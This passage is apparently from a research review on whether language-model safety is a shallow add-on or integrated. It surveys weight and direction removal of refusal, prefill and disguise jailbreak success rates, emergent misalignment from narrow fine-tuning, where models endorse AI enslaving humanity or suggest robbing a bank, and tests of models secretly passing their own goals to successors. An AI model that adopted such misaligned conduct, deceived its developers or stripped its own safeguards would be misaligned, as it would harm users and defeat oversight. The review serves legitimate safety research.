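The 13-number result is therefore closer to the fine-tuning experiments in which a few examples removed or restored refusal, because in both cases the model could already do what the training brought out. It is a poor match for the 3% of weights that Wei and colleagues removed. To compare refusal with mathematics directly, researchers could apply the 13-number method to refusal and check whether it needs more or fewer numbers.

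Removing a super weight damages everything the model does, while removing safety-critical weights mostly damages refusal. Super weights therefore show that a part can be small without being superficial, but they don't settle whether a part that is both small and separable must be superficial. To test that, researchers need another ability that they can remove while leaving the rest of the model mostly intact.

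Mathematics may be such an ability. In *Math Neurosurgery*, Christ, Gottesman and colleagues (2024) used much the same subtraction as Wei and colleagues, with mathematics problems in place of refusals. They scored each weight by its size times the strength of the signals passing through it. In five models with 1 to 8 billion weights, removing the weights specific to mathematics destroyed the ability to solve word problems. Reading comprehension and general knowledge fell about as much as when the researchers removed the same number of random weights. When they skipped the subtraction, all three abilities collapsed.

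Wei and colleagues had found the same pattern for refusal. If this pattern shows that alignment is superficial, it should also show that mathematical ability is superficial. Christ and colleagues also found the mathematics weights spread roughly evenly through the layers they examined, so these weights were separable without being confined to one place.

The match isn't exact. For a Llama model with 1 billion weights, removal worked best when the researchers began with the top 15% of weights for each task, so removing mathematics may take a larger cut than removing refusal. The model also had to write out its solutions to the mathematics problems, whereas on the other tests it only had to choose between given answers. A model can be badly damaged and still do well on multiple-choice tests. When Subramanian and colleagues removed two super weights from OLMo 7B, its ability to predict ordinary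 text collapsed, yet it still answered 60.5% of the science questions correctly, down from 73.3%. Some of the "mathematics" weights may therefore just help a model write long, coherent text. Wei and colleagues also measured ordinary ability with multiple-choice tests, so there could be similar damage behind their 3% figure.

The evidence is mixed on whether safety is unusually easy to separate from other abilities. This subtraction separated mathematics from other abilities, but when Orgad and colleagues used factual knowledge as a control, they failed to separate it from harmful answers.

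### What damage reveals about function

All these removal experiments rely on the assumption that if removing a part stops a behaviour, the part's function was to produce that behaviour. Jonas and Kording tested this reasoning in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* (2017), using a machine that engineers understand completely. They simulated the processor of an early games console, removed its 3,510 transistors one at a time, and checked whether it could still start Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall.

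Removing any of 1,565 transistors made no difference, removing any of another 1,560 stopped all three games, and removing any of the remaining 385 stopped one or two. Jonas and Kording explain that each transistor helps with a simple operation such as addition, which one game happens to need while starting up and the others don't. They call it "grossly misleading" to conclude, as a researcher who knew nothing about computers might, that some are "Donkey Kong transistors".

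Calling a weight a "refusal weight" may be a similar mistake. Researchers usually compare refusal with a handful of ordinary tests, just as Jonas and Kording compared three games. A weight that seems to serve only refusal might help with something more basic that those tests don't require, such as opening an answer with "I" or contradicting the user. Disrupting such an operation could explain why truthfulness dropped after Arditi and colleagues cancelled the refusal direction.

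Jonas and Kording note that the comparison is limited because a processor is a designed machine with far fewer parts than a brain. Language models differ from both. They also think removing parts would reveal more if researchers could make the system repeat a single simple operation.

Locating a behaviour can mislead in another way. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, asked whether knowing where a model holds a fact helps someone change it. They worked with GPT-J, a model with 6 billion weights, and 652 facts that it knew, such as the country in which the Autonomous University of Madrid is located. To locate a fact, they scrambled the model's input for the university's name, restored the original activations in a few layers at a time, and measured how much of the correct answer's probability came back:

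recovery = (P_restored − P_scrambled) / (P_original − P_scrambled)

If the probability of "Spain" falls from 0.9 to 0.1 and restoring some layers brings it back to 0.5, the recovery is 0.5. The researchers then edited one layer's weights to make the model give a false answer, such as Sweden, and compared the edit's success with the recovery at that layer.

The recovery score didn't predict editing success. At the layer normally used for editing, the correlation was slightly negative, at −0.13. The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variation in success, and adding the recovery score explained only another 0.1%. Part of the reason is that average success was above 96% at every layer tested except the last, which left little variation to explain. But with other editing methods and other goals, including erasing a fact, the recovery score still explained at most 3.2% beyond the choice of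 layer.

Hase and colleagues suggest that an edit at one layer can override information from another, because every layer adds to the same running signal. The best place to change a model's output therefore need not be where the model carries the relevant information. An edit that changes refusal, for example, need not be made where the model recognises harm or decides what to do about it. This would also help explain how Orgad and colleagues could remove refusal with two sets of weights that had almost nothing in common.

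Defenders of removal experiments can reply that better designs support stronger conclusions. Suppose mathematics needs 80% of some shared capacity and reading needs 40%. Damage that leaves 60% will stop mathematics and spare reading, even though both use the same capacity. No loss of that capacity could stop reading and spare mathematics, so if some other damage does, the two abilities must differ in what they need. The double dissociation between refusing harmful requests and writing harmful answers, in which each was removed while the other was spared, is therefore stronger evidence than either removal alone. Christ and colleagues removed mathematics while sparing reading, but not the reverse.

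Matched controls test whether any damage of the same size would have had the same effect. One kind removes an equal number of random weights, and another compares removing one super weight with removing 7,000 other large weights. The mathematics and harmful-answer experiments both included a random control, so general damage doesn't explain their results.

Even a double dissociation doesn't show what the parts do. If removing one transistor stops only Donkey Kong and removing another stops only Space Invaders, the two games are doubly dissociated, but neither transistor's function is to run a particular game. The same could be true of refusing and complying. To find out what a refusal component does, researchers could remove it and test the model on tasks that share only some of the steps in a refusal, such as correcting a false premise, admitting that a question lacks information, writing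 a character who turns down a bribe, or warning about a danger while still answering. If the model fails at all of them, the component probably does something more general than refusing harmful requests, and the pattern of failures would help to identify what that is.

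## Narrow training that changes broad conduct

Most of the experiments so far altered refusal or harmful answers and then measured those same behaviours. To find out how a model's behaviours are connected, researchers can train it to misbehave in one narrow way and then test it on other topics. They call it emergent misalignment when the misconduct spreads to unrelated questions. This shouldn't happen if the model's alignment is a collection of separate filters, since weakening the filter for computer code would leave the others in place.

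### From insecure code to broad misconduct

Betley, Warncke and colleagues discovered the effect in 2025 and described it in *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment* (*Nature*, 2026). They fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 programming requests, each paired with an answer with a security flaw. According to Nature Asia's press summary, the original model rarely wrote insecure code, while the fine-tuned one did so more than 80% of the time. About 20% of the fine-tuned model's answers to a set of unrelated questions were also misaligned, compared with none of the original model's. These included violent advice and claims that AI should enslave humanity. The effect also appeared in other models, including one of Alibaba's Qwen coding models.

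The rate depends heavily on the questions. As Nadaf (2026) notes in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, the 20% comes from eight selected questions. The rate was 6% on a set of 48 questions that the researchers had fixed in advance.

In one control, Betley and colleagues kept the flawed code but presented it as material for a security course, and most of the broad misalignment disappeared. The code was nearly identical, so the model must have been responding to something else, perhaps the intent that the examples implied. Nadaf didn't see this difference in a smaller Qwen model with 14 billion weights. Between 1.8% and 5.2% of its answers were misaligned after training on insecure code, and between 4.5% and 8.0% after training on the educational version. Because these rates are so low, the result may be weak evidence about larger models, but it matters because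 the claim that models respond to intent depends heavily on this control.

In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI fine-tuned GPT-4o on wrong answers in eight areas other than code, including health, law and car maintenance. Every set of wrong answers caused broad misalignment, while the matching sets of correct answers didn't. After training on bad advice about cars, the model answered a request for quick ways to make money with suggestions such as robbing a bank.

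The researchers repeated the experiment on a version of GPT-4o that had never had safety training, and it became about as misaligned as the ordinary version. This rules out the simplest explanation on the add-on reading, that narrow training breaks a safety control and exposes the behavior underneath. The version without safety training had no such control to break, yet it had behaved well on most of the test questions before the narrow training. It scored 7% for misalignment then, mostly because of a few specific faults. Much of a model's ordinary good conduct evidently doesn't come from learning to refuse.

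### How small the change can be

Turner and colleagues, whose work Wang and colleagues summarise, produced emergent misalignment by adding a single rank to one weight table W:

W′x = Wx + (a · x) b

Here x is the activation entering the table, a is the rank's input pattern, and b is its output pattern. Training adjusts only a and b. For a table with 5,120 rows and 5,120 columns, a and b together contain 10,240 numbers, while the table contains about 26 million. Turner and colleagues found that models with as few as 14 billion weights could give misaligned answers 40% of the time while 99% of their answers stayed coherent, though this result may not have come from the smallest update.

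So few numbers can't encode how to be malicious about money, marriage and politics. The model must already have had most of what it needed, as in the case of the 13 numbers that improved mathematics.

Soligo and colleagues looked for that shared ingredient in the activations. They took a misaligned model's average activations on its misaligned answers and subtracted the average on its aligned ones, the same method that gives the refusal direction. Adding the resulting direction to an aligned model made it misaligned, and cancelling it in models trained on other kinds of bad advice made them better behaved. Directions from different datasets were also very similar, with cosines mostly above 0.8. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) adds that some of the attention heads involved are in the same locations in models with different narrow training, and that at three of these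 locations one model's activations can partly replace another's.

But the similarity may come partly from the format of the examples. The datasets that Soligo and colleagues compared all consisted of people asking for advice. In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) found a cosine of 0.77 between the directions for bad medical and bad financial advice in an OLMo model, but −0.04 between those for bad medical advice and insecure code. Cancelling the insecure-code direction in the model trained on medical advice made it more misaligned. There may therefore be several small changes that each lead to broad misconduct, rather than one direction for being bad.

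### Characters from pretraining

Wang and colleagues compared the activity of 2.1 million features in GPT-4o before and after narrow training. They took the 1,000 whose activity had risen most and added each one separately to the original model to see which caused misconduct. The feature with the strongest effect responded to the speech of morally questionable characters in ordinary text. Adding this "toxic persona" feature made the original model answer like a comic-book villain, and subtracting it reduced misconduct in the fine-tuned models. Several other features with strong effects were related to sarcasm, including sarcastic bad advice.

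Their explanation is close to the persona selection model. Strengthening a character who would give bad advice about cars is an efficient way for a model to predict such advice, but it also strengthens the character's other habits. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) looked for the origin of such features. They searched a million web documents for text matching the features that caused misconduct in four open models, and kept finding stories about villains and domination.

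A reinforcement learning experiment gives some further support. Wang and colleagues rewarded a reasoning model, o3-mini, for wrong answers without giving it any examples to copy. It too became broadly misaligned, and in its written reasoning it sometimes described itself as a "bad boy" character. A reward carries little information, so the model probably found a bad character it could already represent instead of building a new one.

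Still, "the bad character" is a simplification. Adding the toxic persona feature made the model recommend breaking the law more often but did not increase its factual errors, whereas adding a sarcasm feature did. Models trained on insecure code were more likely to talk about control and violate privacy, while models trained on bad advice were more likely to harm the user. Narrow training can also weaken good traits. In *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment*, OpenAI researchers found features that had become less active after such training. Strengthening them again could improve a misaligned model's conduct, but weakening many of them in the original model did little to make it misaligned.

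The misaligned GPT-4o recovered as quickly as other models recovered refusal. Retraining it on about 120 examples of secure code almost eliminated misaligned answers. Retraining it on a similar amount of good health advice left 0.5% of answers misaligned, which suggests that good conduct also spreads between topics. But the model retrained on health advice was still more likely to write insecure code than the one retrained on secure code, so the health advice did more to stop misalignment from spreading to other topics than to remove the original habit.

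### Learning the narrow habit without the spread

If the narrow habit and the broad misconduct use different parts of a model, it should be possible to prevent one and keep the other. Orgad and colleagues tested this in the same three models, with the signed scores they had used for harmful answers. Before fine-tuning each model on a narrow kind of bad answer, such as bad medical advice, they removed the weights that most supported that kind of answer, except those that ordinary tasks need. The removed weights made up at most 0.01% of each model.

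Removing the weights reduced broad misalignment in all three models, whether they had been trained on medicine, finance or extreme sports. In most cases this worked even when the researchers had found the weights using one topic and trained the model on another. Removing random weights of similar size had no such effect. When someone said she had had enough of her husband and asked what to do, an unedited model trained on bad medical advice suggested stealing from him to gain leverage, while the edited model suggested a couples' therapist.

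The edited models still learned the narrow habit. They gave bad advice on the training topic roughly as strongly as the unedited models did, so the edit hadn't simply blocked learning. In some cases the edit had side effects, including a significant loss of programming skill in one Qwen model.

A finding cited in *We need a better way to evaluate emergent misalignment* (Hao and Andrews, 2026) suggests why this is possible: a generally misaligned model consistently fits narrow bad examples better than a narrowly misaligned one. Training on such examples would then produce general misalignment whenever it could. Orgad and colleagues may have prevented that, leaving training to produce a narrower change.

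Nadaf got a less selective result by working on activations. He told the 14-billion-weight Qwen model that a speaker was either reckless or careful, and used the difference in its activations to find a small set of persona directions. Cancelling these throughout training on bad advice cut broad misalignment from 27.7% to zero, while cancelling random directions left it at 27.5%. Adding them to the original model raised its misalignment to as much as 45.4%. But cancelling them during training also eliminated the narrow habit of giving bad advice on the trained subject. Giving reckless advice about one subject may be part of being a reckless character, or the method may have stopped the model from representing any bad character.

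In Orgad and colleagues' experiments, removing the weights behind harmful answers helped only occasionally, and by much less. This suggests that models rely on largely separate mechanisms to answer harmful requests and to give harmful replies to harmless questions.

Results for refusal are similar but less consistent. In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) made a Qwen model give misaligned answers to harmless questions, but found no strong effect on its responses to a standard set of harmful requests. In *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) compared eight models and found a large increase in dangerous answers in one, a moderate increase in another and much smaller changes in the other six. So in many models, general character can deteriorate while refusal stays mostly intact. If refusal were simply one expression of that character, the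 two should get worse together. These results favour a mixed account, in which broad conduct is integrated and refusal is at least partly an add-on.

### Whether the spread involves values

The argument for the integration reading is that training on one topic can change conduct on many others only if something in the model connects them. Such a connection is hard to dispute, but it doesn't have to consist of values. In pretraining text, the same people often cheat, lie and threaten others, so a model could learn that these behaviours go together without valuing their opposites.

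*Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026) shows that the effects of narrow training can spread even when the tasks have no moral content. Its small models learned artificial tasks, each with an "aligned" and a "misaligned" variant. One task, for example, contrasted first with last. After alignment training on the aligned variant, narrow training on the misaligned one still affected behavior in other tasks and domains. For a hard task, the ratio of this spread to the narrow change rose from about 0.20 to 0.37 as pretraining included more of the misaligned variant. For an easy task, pretraining made little difference. A model can therefore learn a general switch between two ways of behaving, and what looks like a change of values could be such a switch.

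The way the effect spreads in larger models also looks partly like ordinary generalisation. Li and colleagues measured how far each test question lay from the narrow training data in the original model's activations. The further the question was from that data, the less evil the trained model's answer tended to be, with an average correlation of −0.73 across 12 combinations of model and data. For the same models without the narrow training, the correlation was only −0.07. They calculated these correlations from averages over groups of up to 20 questions, so distance probably predicts individual answers less well.

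Changing only the format of the examples, from advice to code or the reverse, reduced misalignment by an average of 52.5%. When the researchers instructed a model to play an evil character, its answers showed no trend with distance. They conclude that narrow training doesn't replace the whole character. A person who became malicious would presumably be malicious about everything, not only when a question resembled a request for medical advice.

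This weakens the idea of a complete change of persona more than the integration reading, because a widely connected value can still influence some questions more than others. The distances came from the original model, so the connections were there before the narrow training. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) found in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* that even the base model's activations could predict how aligned particular answers would be after narrow training. The evidence supports the view that connections formed in pretraining still govern the assistant's conduct. Whether to call those connections values depends partly on what else a value is required to do.

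### How much models differ

Domingues and colleagues fine-tuned their eight open models on 13 narrow datasets and measured eight kinds of misconduct, such as deception, discrimination and flattery. They left out test questions from the same subject as the training data. Because some models already misbehaved more often than others, they expressed each change as a share of the room left for things to get worse:

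Δ = (rate after − rate before) / (1 − rate before)

A rise from 60% to 80% gives a Δ of 0.5, the same as a rise from zero to 50%. Averaged over all datasets and kinds of misconduct, Δ ranged from 0.565 for Ministral 3 14B to 0.001 for Qwen3.8 27B. Size didn't explain the difference, since the second most affected model was the largest, with 70 billion weights. Training on good answers to the same prompts caused almost no change.

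Both extremes are hard to interpret. Ministral lost almost seven points on tests of ability, so some of its apparent misconduct may be incompetence. The Qwen model has an unusual design, and the fine-tuning method left part of 48 of its 64 layers untouched, which may explain why it was hard to change better than a stable character does. Each combination of model and dataset had only one training run.

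The amount of bad data also doesn't determine the result. *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* (2026) reports that one 5% subset of the harmful examples produced 20% misalignment and another produced up to 60%.

Domingues and colleagues' results suggest that different kinds of misconduct are connected, but only loosely. A model's score on Betley and colleagues' eight questions accounted for about 60% of the variation in its profile across eight kinds of misconduct. That share should be close to 100%, apart from noise, if misconduct had a single cause, and much lower if each kind had its own filter. However, some of the 60% may only reflect how strongly fine-tuning affects a model in general. Among pairs of models with identical scores on the eight questions, 68% differed by more than 0.20 on at least one kind of misconduct, most often deception. Models trained on insecure code scored an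 average of zero on the eight questions but 0.18 for discrimination. A short set of questions can therefore miss much of what changed.

### Integrated is not the same as robust

Emergent misalignment is awkward for anyone who hopes that integrated values are safe values. The same experiments that show conduct to be connected across topics also show that a few thousand examples can turn much of it bad. Two quantities help to keep these findings apart:

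integration = (average change in other behaviours) / (change in the trained behaviour)

robustness = amount of training needed to produce a given change

If 100 examples of insecure code change a model's coding by 80 points and its other conduct by 60, its integration is 60/80, or 0.75. A second model that needs 10,000 examples for the same changes is equally integrated but a hundred times as robust. A third model whose coding changes after 100 examples, while its other conduct stays the same, is as fragile as the first but has an integration of 0. For GPT-4o, the published figures give an integration of about 20/80, or 0.25, on the eight selected questions and 6/80, or 0.075, on the wider set. These estimates are crude because insecure code and malicious answers aren't measured on a common scale.

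Integration can even reduce robustness. Connected values can support each other, but damage to one can also spread to the rest. Bad training on code would damage only behavior on code if a model had a separate filter for each topic, but when its values are connected, the damage can reach conduct that nobody was training or checking.

What a model represents may be more stable than what it does. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) describes a Llama model with 70 billion weights that gave misaligned answers 40.7% of the time after training on risky financial advice. Its score on an honesty test fell from 56.3% to 46.2%. The researchers then strengthened the direction for honesty they had found in the model before this training. The score rose to between 75% and 79%, above its original level, so the representation of honesty had survived.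 But 21 to 24% of answers were still misaligned. Training on bad financial advice had damaged the model's honesty, so honesty was connected to the rest of its conduct, but restoring honesty repaired only part of that conduct.

Quick repair shouldn't be too reassuring either. When Rao and colleagues retrained a misaligned model on good financial advice, 40 examples seemed to correct it, and the correction appeared to withstand a second round of bad advice. But the good answers were longer than the bad ones, and when the researchers matched the lengths, most of the rapid recovery disappeared and the model could become misaligned again. Domingues and colleagues also cite work in which a treated model passed the usual tests but misbehaved when a prompt contained a specific trigger.

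Narrow training easily reverses even conduct that is connected across many topics, which gives supporters of the add-on reading one more reason not to treat easy reversal as a sign of thin alignment. Supporters of the integration reading can show that a small change affects widely connected traits, but they need separate evidence that those traits will hold under pressure.

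## Whether other training makes safety deeper

Safety might be easy to remove only because of how developers usually train models. If so, different training should make it harder to remove or to separate from the rest of the model. Researchers have tested this by comparing post-training methods, training models to refuse partway through an answer, and bringing safety into pretraining.

Safety that comes from other training is often called "deeper," which can mean several things. A model may lack dangerous knowledge, so that it couldn't help with a harmful request even if it complied. It may have the knowledge but refuse in a way that is harder to undo. Or its values may be better connected to its conduct, so that they affect what it does even when there is nothing to refuse. Only this last sense bears directly on the integration reading, because refusal can be impossible to remove and still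 work only as a filter.

### Three ways to teach refusal

In *Beyond Shallow Alignment*, Nguyen, Dras and Naseem (2026) trained the base versions of three models with 8 or 9 billion weights, each in three ways: plain imitation of good answers, imitation of answers that first explained why a request was safe or harmful, and preference training. The first figure in each cell below is the attack success rate on 420 harmful prompts, and the second is the share of 250 harmless but suspicious-sounding requests that the model refused.

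| Training | Llama 3.1 8B | Gemma 2 9B | Qwen3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 65.5% / 6.0% | 72.1% / 0.4% | 33.3% / 17.2% |
| Imitation | 34.3% / 59.6% | 31.0% / 36.0% | 7.4% / 62.4% |
| Imitation with reasoning | 6.7% / 42.8% | 7.9% / 0.8% | 4.3% / 24.0% |
| Preferences | 1.2% / 34.4% | 0.0% / 31.6% | 3.8% / 32.0% |

Plain imitation did worst on both measures in almost every case. But preference training used a different set of 11,179 prompts from a safety collection, while only 4,000 of the 20,000 prompts for the other two methods came from that collection. Some of preference training's advantage may therefore come from the data.

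The training method also changed how the models computed refusal. In all three models, the refusal directions after plain imitation and preference training were more similar to each other than to the direction after training with reasoning. Nguyen and colleagues also swapped the activations of individual components between harmful and harmless prompts to see which ones affected refusal. The same training can produce different mechanisms in different models. In Llama, a single attention head that worked against refusal had the largest effect after plain imitation. After training with reasoning, one late layer outside attention dominated, and after preference training the effect was spread over several such layers. In Gemma, plain imitation and preference training both spread the effect fairly evenly, but training with reasoning didn't. In Qwen, components outside attention dominated after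 all three kinds of training.

To test how stable these findings were, the researchers repeatedly resampled the prompts and ranked the components again. The rankings in Gemma had a correlation of 0.93 after training with reasoning, but only 0.45 after plain imitation and 0.39 after preference training. For Llama the figures were 0.81, 0.75 and 0.63, and for Qwen they were all between 0.79 and 0.90. If many components have nearly equal effects, as in Gemma, a small change in the prompts will reorder them, so a low correlation doesn't necessarily mean that refusal is fragile.

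Nguyen and colleagues suspect that safety training can produce a shortcut that reacts to particular words. They argue that refusal learned through plain imitation is vulnerable to role play and similar framing because it relies on attention heads, which are sensitive to wording. This explanation fits Llama better than Gemma. Gemma's refusal was spread across many components after both plain imitation and preference training. Yet attacks succeeded 31% of the time after plain imitation and never after preference training, so the arrangement of the components evidently doesn't determine how safe the model is.

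How far refusal could be separated from other abilities depended more on the model than on the training. Strengthening the refusal direction in Llama reduced its score on a test of general knowledge from around 30% to between 0 and 4%, whichever method the researchers had used. In Gemma, the score hardly moved. (The same nominal change may be larger relative to Llama's activations, so Llama's collapse could partly reflect a harder push.)

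Nguyen and colleagues conclude that no method achieved all three of their goals: refusal spread over many components, safety they could strengthen without harming ability, and behaviour they could correct with small edits. These are sensible engineering goals, but they conflict as signs of depth, because safety that developers can adjust without touching anything else looks more like an add-on. In OLMo 3, too, harmful answers became easier to separate from other abilities as post-training went on. Better training may therefore make a model both safer and more modular in its safety.

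### Refusing partway through an answer

Ordinary safety training mostly changes how an answer begins, so an obvious remedy is to train the model on what comes later. Zhou and colleagues argued that models lose track of harm once they start to comply, and they applied this remedy. They first trained a small classifier to recognise harmful intent from a model's activations, however the answer was phrased. Then they gave the model the beginnings of compliant answers and used reinforcement learning to penalise it for every further harmful token, so that it scored best by breaking off at once.

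The training cut the success rate of attacks in which testers wrote the start of the model's answer from 51% to zero in Llama 3.1 8B and from 27% to zero in the Llama 2 7B chat model. These attacks closely resemble the training. Attacks that disguise a request as a programming task resemble it less, and their success rate fell from 96% to 24% in Llama 3.1 and from 80% to 26% in Llama 2. The training had some effect on unfamiliar attacks, but about a quarter of these still succeeded. Many of the comparison figures come from other teams' papers, which may have measured success differently.

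Phan and colleagues propose an alternative that requires no training. It interrupts the answer at intervals and asks the model whether what it has written is harmful. In the same comparison, this reduced attack success on Llama 3.1 to 0.3% when testers wrote the start of the answer, and to 36% when they disguised the request. The model could evidently still recognise harm partway through an answer when prompted to check, which supports the idea that much of the problem is a weak connection between recognising harm and acting on it.

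### Whether reasoning models are safer

A model that reasons before it answers has more chances to notice that something is wrong. *What Matters For Safety Alignment?* (Li, Zhen and colleagues, 2026) compared 32 open models from 13 families, with 3 billion to 235 billion weights. The three safest were all reasoning models: OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B and GPT-OSS-120B, and a version of Alibaba's Qwen3-Next. Size made no consistent difference. But this ranking doesn't isolate the effect of reasoning, because the developers also used different data and put different amounts of effort into safety.

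Models that can switch reasoning on and off allow a fairer comparison. On one set of harmful requests, four such models gave unsafe responses 16.3% of the time with reasoning and 9.3% without it. However, a response counted as unsafe if either the reasoning or the final answer was harmful. With reasoning on, the final answers alone were unsafe 10.8% of the time, so most of the gap came from harmful material in the reasoning, sometimes followed by a refusal.

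Reasoning helped more when testers wrote the start of the model's response. On one test, 35.2% of GPT-OSS-120B's responses were unsafe without reasoning, and none were unsafe with it. In examples from the study, models abandon a harmful opening during their reasoning.

Learning to reason can also make a model less safe. After Llama 3.1 70B was trained on the written reasoning of DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model, the attack success rate on one test rose from 7.9% to 58.6%. This resembles the loss of refusal after other harmless fine-tuning. But in Nguyen and colleagues' experiment, the model learned to reason about whether to help, and attack success fell. The effect on safety therefore seems to depend more on what a model learns to reason about than on whether it reasons.

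### Safety from the start

Researchers have changed pretraining in several ways. For SafeLM, a model with 1.7 billion weights released in 2025, Maini and colleagues rewrote moderately unsafe web pages to explain the dangers and turned the worst ones into refusals and educational articles. *Can Native Safety Travel?* (Shang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared SafeLM with a standard model after both had the same safety post-training. In *Beyond Safe Data*, Li and colleagues inserted a short judgement of safety after every hundred words or so of pretraining text. O'Brien and colleagues filtered dangerous biology out of the pretraining text for a model called Deep Ignorance. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) added documents about AI systems that behave well.

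| Change to pretraining | Comparison model | Before further fine-tuning | After further fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe text rewritten (SafeLM) | Standard model with the same post-training | Attack success 0.2%, against 2.6% | 0.8%, against 14.2%, after school mathematics |
| Safety judgements inserted | Standard model with ordinary safety post-training | Near zero for both on direct requests | 7%, against more than 75%, after harmful examples |
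| Dangerous biology removed | Another model, trained afterwards to suppress the knowledge | 24.6% correct on dangerous biology, against 28.1% | 25.2%, against 36.3%, after school mathematics |
| Documents about well-behaved AI added | Same design without the documents, and the same post-training | Misaligned choices 9%, against 34% | Little change in either after programming and multiple-choice questions |

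### Refusal that is harder to remove

SafeLM kept its refusals far better than the standard model, but it was also much less capable. On a broad knowledge test where guessing would score 25%, it scored 26.6% and the standard model scored 49.6%. A model that knows less writes fewer answers that a judge would count as harmful, so SafeLM's low capability could explain some of its apparent safety.

Shang and colleagues' next experiment makes this explanation less likely. They used SafeLM to teach the standard model, the student. The student wrote its own answers, and at each token training reduced the Kullback–Leibler divergence of its probabilities from SafeLM's. Qi and colleagues had used the same measure to compare chat models with base models. If the student gives a harmful next word a probability of 0.5 and SafeLM gives it 0.01, the divergence is about 1.6, so training pushes the student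 strongly away from that word.

The student kept its general ability, and fine-tuning on mathematics raised the success rate of attacks on it by 5.0 points, compared with 11.6 points for the standard model after ordinary safety training. Two controls help explain the difference. The student lost as much safety as before when its teacher had received only ordinary safety training, and also when it learned from SafeLM's answers instead of its own. SafeLM rarely starts a harmful answer, so its answers don't show a student how to recover from one. This fits the idea that safety is shallow partly because ordinary training gives models little practice beyond a safe opening.

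It also means a model can become harder to change even if its pretraining didn't include safety from the start. But the benefit was smaller in two larger Llama students, and when at least 20% of the fine-tuning examples were harmful, the student was no safer than a model with ordinary safety training. SafeLM itself did better, with an attack success rate of 23% when 20% of the examples were harmful and 41% when 40% were. In *Beyond Safe Data*, the rate rose above 75% after fine-tuning on harmful examples. The two teams used different data and judges, but neither found that rewriting the pretraining text makes refusal permanent.

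The inserted safety judgements held up better in that comparison. Each is a written verdict of "Safe" or "Unsafe", and the model stops writing after an unsafe verdict. When Li and colleagues fine-tuned models on harmful examples, those that had learned this behaviour only in post-training soon lost it, while those that had also been trained on it in pretraining kept it longer.

But the low figure in the table requires the company that runs the model to use two safeguards. The researchers mixed about 30 of the original post-training examples into the fine-tuning data and prompted the model to begin with a verdict. Without them, attack success rose from 7% to 79.5% after harmful fine-tuning, and from zero to 20.8% after harmless fine-tuning. Anyone who downloads an open model can leave the safeguards out. Even when the method works, it mainly gives the model a filter for its own writing. The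 filter goes deeper than usual, but the experiment doesn't show whether the model behaves any better when it isn't judging safety.

Starting safety interventions earlier in pretraining doesn't always make refusal more durable either. In *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*, Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026) used the same kinds of rewriting as SafeLM but introduced them at different points. A simple classifier could separate safe from harmful text most cleanly using the representations of models that had seen the rewritten text from the beginning. But refusal survived fine-tuning on mathematics best when the rewriting began after 20% of pretraining, at least with the usual way of generating text.

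### Knowledge that isn't there

Filtering the training data works differently, because a model can't output what it never learned. Fine-tuning on mathematics brought back some of the dangerous biology that the comparison model had learned to suppress, but hardly any in the filtered model from Deep Ignorance. However, the two models differed from the start, and the filtered one was less capable. This fine-tuning also doesn't test what would happen if someone deliberately trained the filtered model on the missing biology.

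Models can sometimes learn what a filter removed from their training data. Li and colleagues showed this with small models trained in an artificial world of drugs and their effects. Saying that a drug causes heart failure counted as a useful warning, while naming a drug in response to a request to cause heart failure counted as harmful. The researchers removed all the harmful examples but kept the warnings. The models still learned to reverse the warnings, and after harmless fine-tuning they answered 43% of harmful requests. Removing the warnings as well brought this close to zero, but accuracy on safe questions fell from 73% to 54%.

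Filtering harmful text out of the training data can also make a model less careful. Among Sam and colleagues' base models, the one trained only on safe text was the most likely to continue a harmful prompt, probably because it had learned less about what makes such text harmful. Filtering can limit the damage a model can do, but it doesn't train the model to avoid doing damage, so its success doesn't support the integration reading.

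### Examples of good conduct

Tice and colleagues came closest to testing whether training can connect values to conduct. They trained models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch. For one model, about 1% of the training text was invented articles, stories and papers in which an AI faces a serious decision and acts well. They then tested the models on scenarios with two choices. In one, a model designing its successor could give it the developers' goals or secretly pass on the model's own goals instead.

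Before post-training, the documents reduced misaligned choices from 45% to 9%. In scenarios drawn from a textbook that the documents hadn't covered, the rate fell from 40% to 6%. After post-training, when the prompt asked for a helpful, honest and harmless assistant, the rates on those textbook scenarios were 7% with the documents and 31% without. The model had learned something more general than the answers to particular questions, which is some of the better evidence that training can make a model behave well in a wider range of situations. What it learned concerned decisions about power and deception rather than refusals.

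Other results make it harder to say that the model had acquired values. Post-training removed most of the differences between models in tests of personality traits such as narcissism. A model that saw added documents about badly behaved AI throughout pretraining made misaligned choices 21% of the time after post-training, compared with 34% for the ordinary model. Tice and colleagues suggest that post-training may target bad conduct more easily when the model has already seen it. The standard OLMo 3 7B, which had none of the special documents but much more training overall, chose the misaligned option 13% of the time. A model can also pick the approved option in a two-choice test without acting on it in a long task.

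Alignment pretraining gave the same 9% after post-training when the documents were added only in the last 1% of base training, so they don't need to be present throughout to get this result. General ability fell by two to four points on average, depending on when the documents were added.

Tice and colleagues looked for signs that further training on programming and multiple-choice questions would pull the models back towards their pretraining behaviour. They found none, and the rate of misaligned choices stayed at about its level after post-training. This was also true of the models without the added documents, so the documents don't explain it. When the researchers instead trained the models on bad medical, financial or sporting advice, all of them became broadly misaligned. The model trained on documents about well-behaved AI was no more resistant than the rest, although the documents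 had made it behave well in a wider range of situations.

Tice and colleagues have released their models, so other researchers could test the integration reading more directly. They could remove refusal from both the model trained with the documents and the one trained without them, then compare the choices each makes about power and deception. If the gap between them remains, the added training has affected conduct that doesn't depend on refusal.

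### What outsiders can learn about closed models

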